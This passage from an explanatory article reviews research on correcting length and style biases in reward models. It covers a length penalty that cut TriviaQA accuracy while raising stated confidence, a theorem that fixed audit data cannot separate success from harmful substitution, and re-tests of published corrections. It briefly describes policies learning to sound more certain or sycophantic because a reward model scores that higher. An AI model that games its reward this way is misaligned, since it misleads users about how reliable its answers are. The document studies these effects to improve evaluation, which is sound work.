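The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU scores showed no problem. But the policy trained with the strongest penalty was 15 percentage points less accurate on TriviaQA and stated higher confidence. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

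The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounts for the rest. The policy may have learned to sound more certain because the reward model scored that higher, or the penalty may have damaged its factual answers while its confidence barely changed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Lamparth and colleagues propose testing whether this reward model gives higher scores to stated confidence when length is equal, but they didn't run that test. They do cite experiments in which other reward models gave higher scores to stated confidence.

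The result is also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and most changes at the weaker penalty are within the margin of error. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can do this kind of harm, but not how often.

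Ferrara and colleagues independently found a similar pattern with formatting. They first tried R-DPO with α at 0.02, the strength its developers had published. The Qwen policy's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the length-adjusted share with Markdown rose to 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent after ordinary DPO. The longer answer had an advantage of about 1 in log-odds in the labels, which a difference of only 50 tokens cancels at this strength. The penalty was probably far too strong for this dataset, so the collapsed policy is weak evidence about milder corrections.

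### Why other features change

Stylistic features are correlated, so a policy can rarely change one alone. By Shapira and colleagues' formula for light training, if a correction subtracts a times the length from the reward, the average of any other feature g changes by approximately

−(a/β) × Cov(g, length)

where the covariance is again over the original policy's answers. Suppose a is 0.5, β is 1, and we measure every feature in standard deviations. Length then falls by 0.5. If confident wording has a correlation of −0.3 with length, because hedging takes words, confidence rises by 0.15. If quality has a correlation of 0.2 with length, quality falls by 0.1. The reward for confidence is the same as before, but the answers that are now more probable are more confident.

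A length penalty could favour sycophantic answers in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. But the researchers found no reliable link between length and sycophancy when they measured sycophancy by the models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault.

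A developer who tests only the corrected reward model can miss such effects. The usual test checks that the reward no longer depends on length across a fixed set of answers. But the policy writes its own answers, in which the features may be correlated differently. Training also moves the policy towards whichever answers the corrected reward favours, and these may be rare or missing in the test set.

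### What an audit can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They compare the policies' average true reward and the average of each spurious feature other than the one the correction targets.

| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
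|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The last column covers changes in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced the policy's flattery of users would count as a success with side effects, even though most developers would welcome that change. The outcome can also depend on which audit data the developer used to build the correction.

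Their main theorem is that no score computed on fixed audit data can always distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every audit answer.

The proof uses an example in which the reward is length + confidence + quality, and only quality matters. The three are uncorrelated in the audit data, and the correction subtracts length. The developer applies the same corrected reward to four starting policies, whose answers differ only in how length correlates with the other features. The results below use β = 1 and set one free value in the example to 0.25.

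| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the reward and the correction are the same in all four cases, so the audit scores are also the same. In the "harmful substitution" case, confidence falls, which most people wouldn't call one bias replacing another. Reversing the sign of the first correlation makes confidence rise, so the theorem doesn't depend on confidence falling.

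The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, since a score that ignores the starting policy can't show how that policy will change. It proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common, so audits could still be informative in most cases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N sampling results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results.

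A developer can also audit answers written by the starting policy. If β is known, the developer can predict the averages after training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). Doing this with both the original and corrected rewards predicts how the correction will change those averages. The predictions become unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

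Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Subtracting a feature from the reward usually changes the spread of the rewards, so a correction can weaken or strengthen the reward's effect on the policy without changing the benchmark score.

A companion theorem shows that a developer can always identify the outcome if they know, for both policies, the average true reward and the average of every listed spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful as a list of what to measure, but developers don't have the true reward in tasks that need a learned one. The length experiment had to use TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy, and measuring only MMLU would have missed the harm. Averages can also hide changes, for instance if a policy becomes more confident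 on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

### Testing published corrections again

Lamparth et al. tested the curve from Huang et al. and the probe from Fein et al. on five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then used each reward model to select one, with and without the correction.

The curve cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over all AlpacaEval prompts together, but raised it slightly within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Some prompts call for longer answers and may also receive higher rewards, so a curve fitted to all prompts together mixes differences between prompts with the reward model's preference within each. The probe cut the within-prompt figure to 0.04.

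The table shows how often the corrected choice beat the uncorrected one on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length, where 50 means no change. It also shows the percentage of choices that were right on school maths.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, curve | AlpacaEval, probe | Maths, uncorrected | Maths, curve | Maths, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7 | 46.2 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
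| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2 | 51.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

Both methods helped some reward models and harmed others. The AllenAI model, which already leaned slightly towards short answers, did worse on AlpacaEval with either one. Most of the effects are small, and the probe's average gain in maths comes entirely from the old DeBERTa model. The researchers also kept the strength of the curve at γ = 1, as Huang and colleagues had done, instead of tuning it for each reward model. Three of the probe's developers also worked on the re-test, so its better results need independent confirmation.

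These results support the warning about audits, because a near-zero correlation over all prompts hid a loss on some reward models. They are not evidence of substitution, since nobody measured confidence, flattery or formatting in the selected answers.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting rewards or preference training. In five, the measured stand-in for true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes only from the re-test above. In one of the other three, R-DPO, the penalty lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from about 56 to 45 per cent at one value of β. Twelve more works, including Crome and the length augmentation by Kim and colleagues, reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen, including patterning, either didn't measure or didn't isolate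 the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

None of the 30 therefore supplied enough evidence to show a clean success by this standard, and none measured confidence in the tuned policy's answers. This missing evidence does not show that the methods failed, and many of them may work well. A modest side effect can also be worth accepting if the answers are better overall.

### What to report for a correction

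For a developer who claims to have removed a bias, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a series of checks:

- Use the corrected reward for best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, and compare the resulting answers with those from the original reward.
- Measure task quality with a test or judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria, and measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the correction targets only one of them.
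- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and build the correction on more than one kind of audit data, such as human and LLM labels.
- Report correlations within prompts, and the spread of the rewards before and after the correction.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.
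- List the features measured, and claim only that there was no substitution among them.

Their own length experiment meets only part of this standard, since it used a single starting policy. It did include a weaker penalty, which didn't improve accuracy either. The checks also depend on someone choosing the right features to measure. A team that followed the list but measured only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the extra Markdown that Ferrara and colleagues found.
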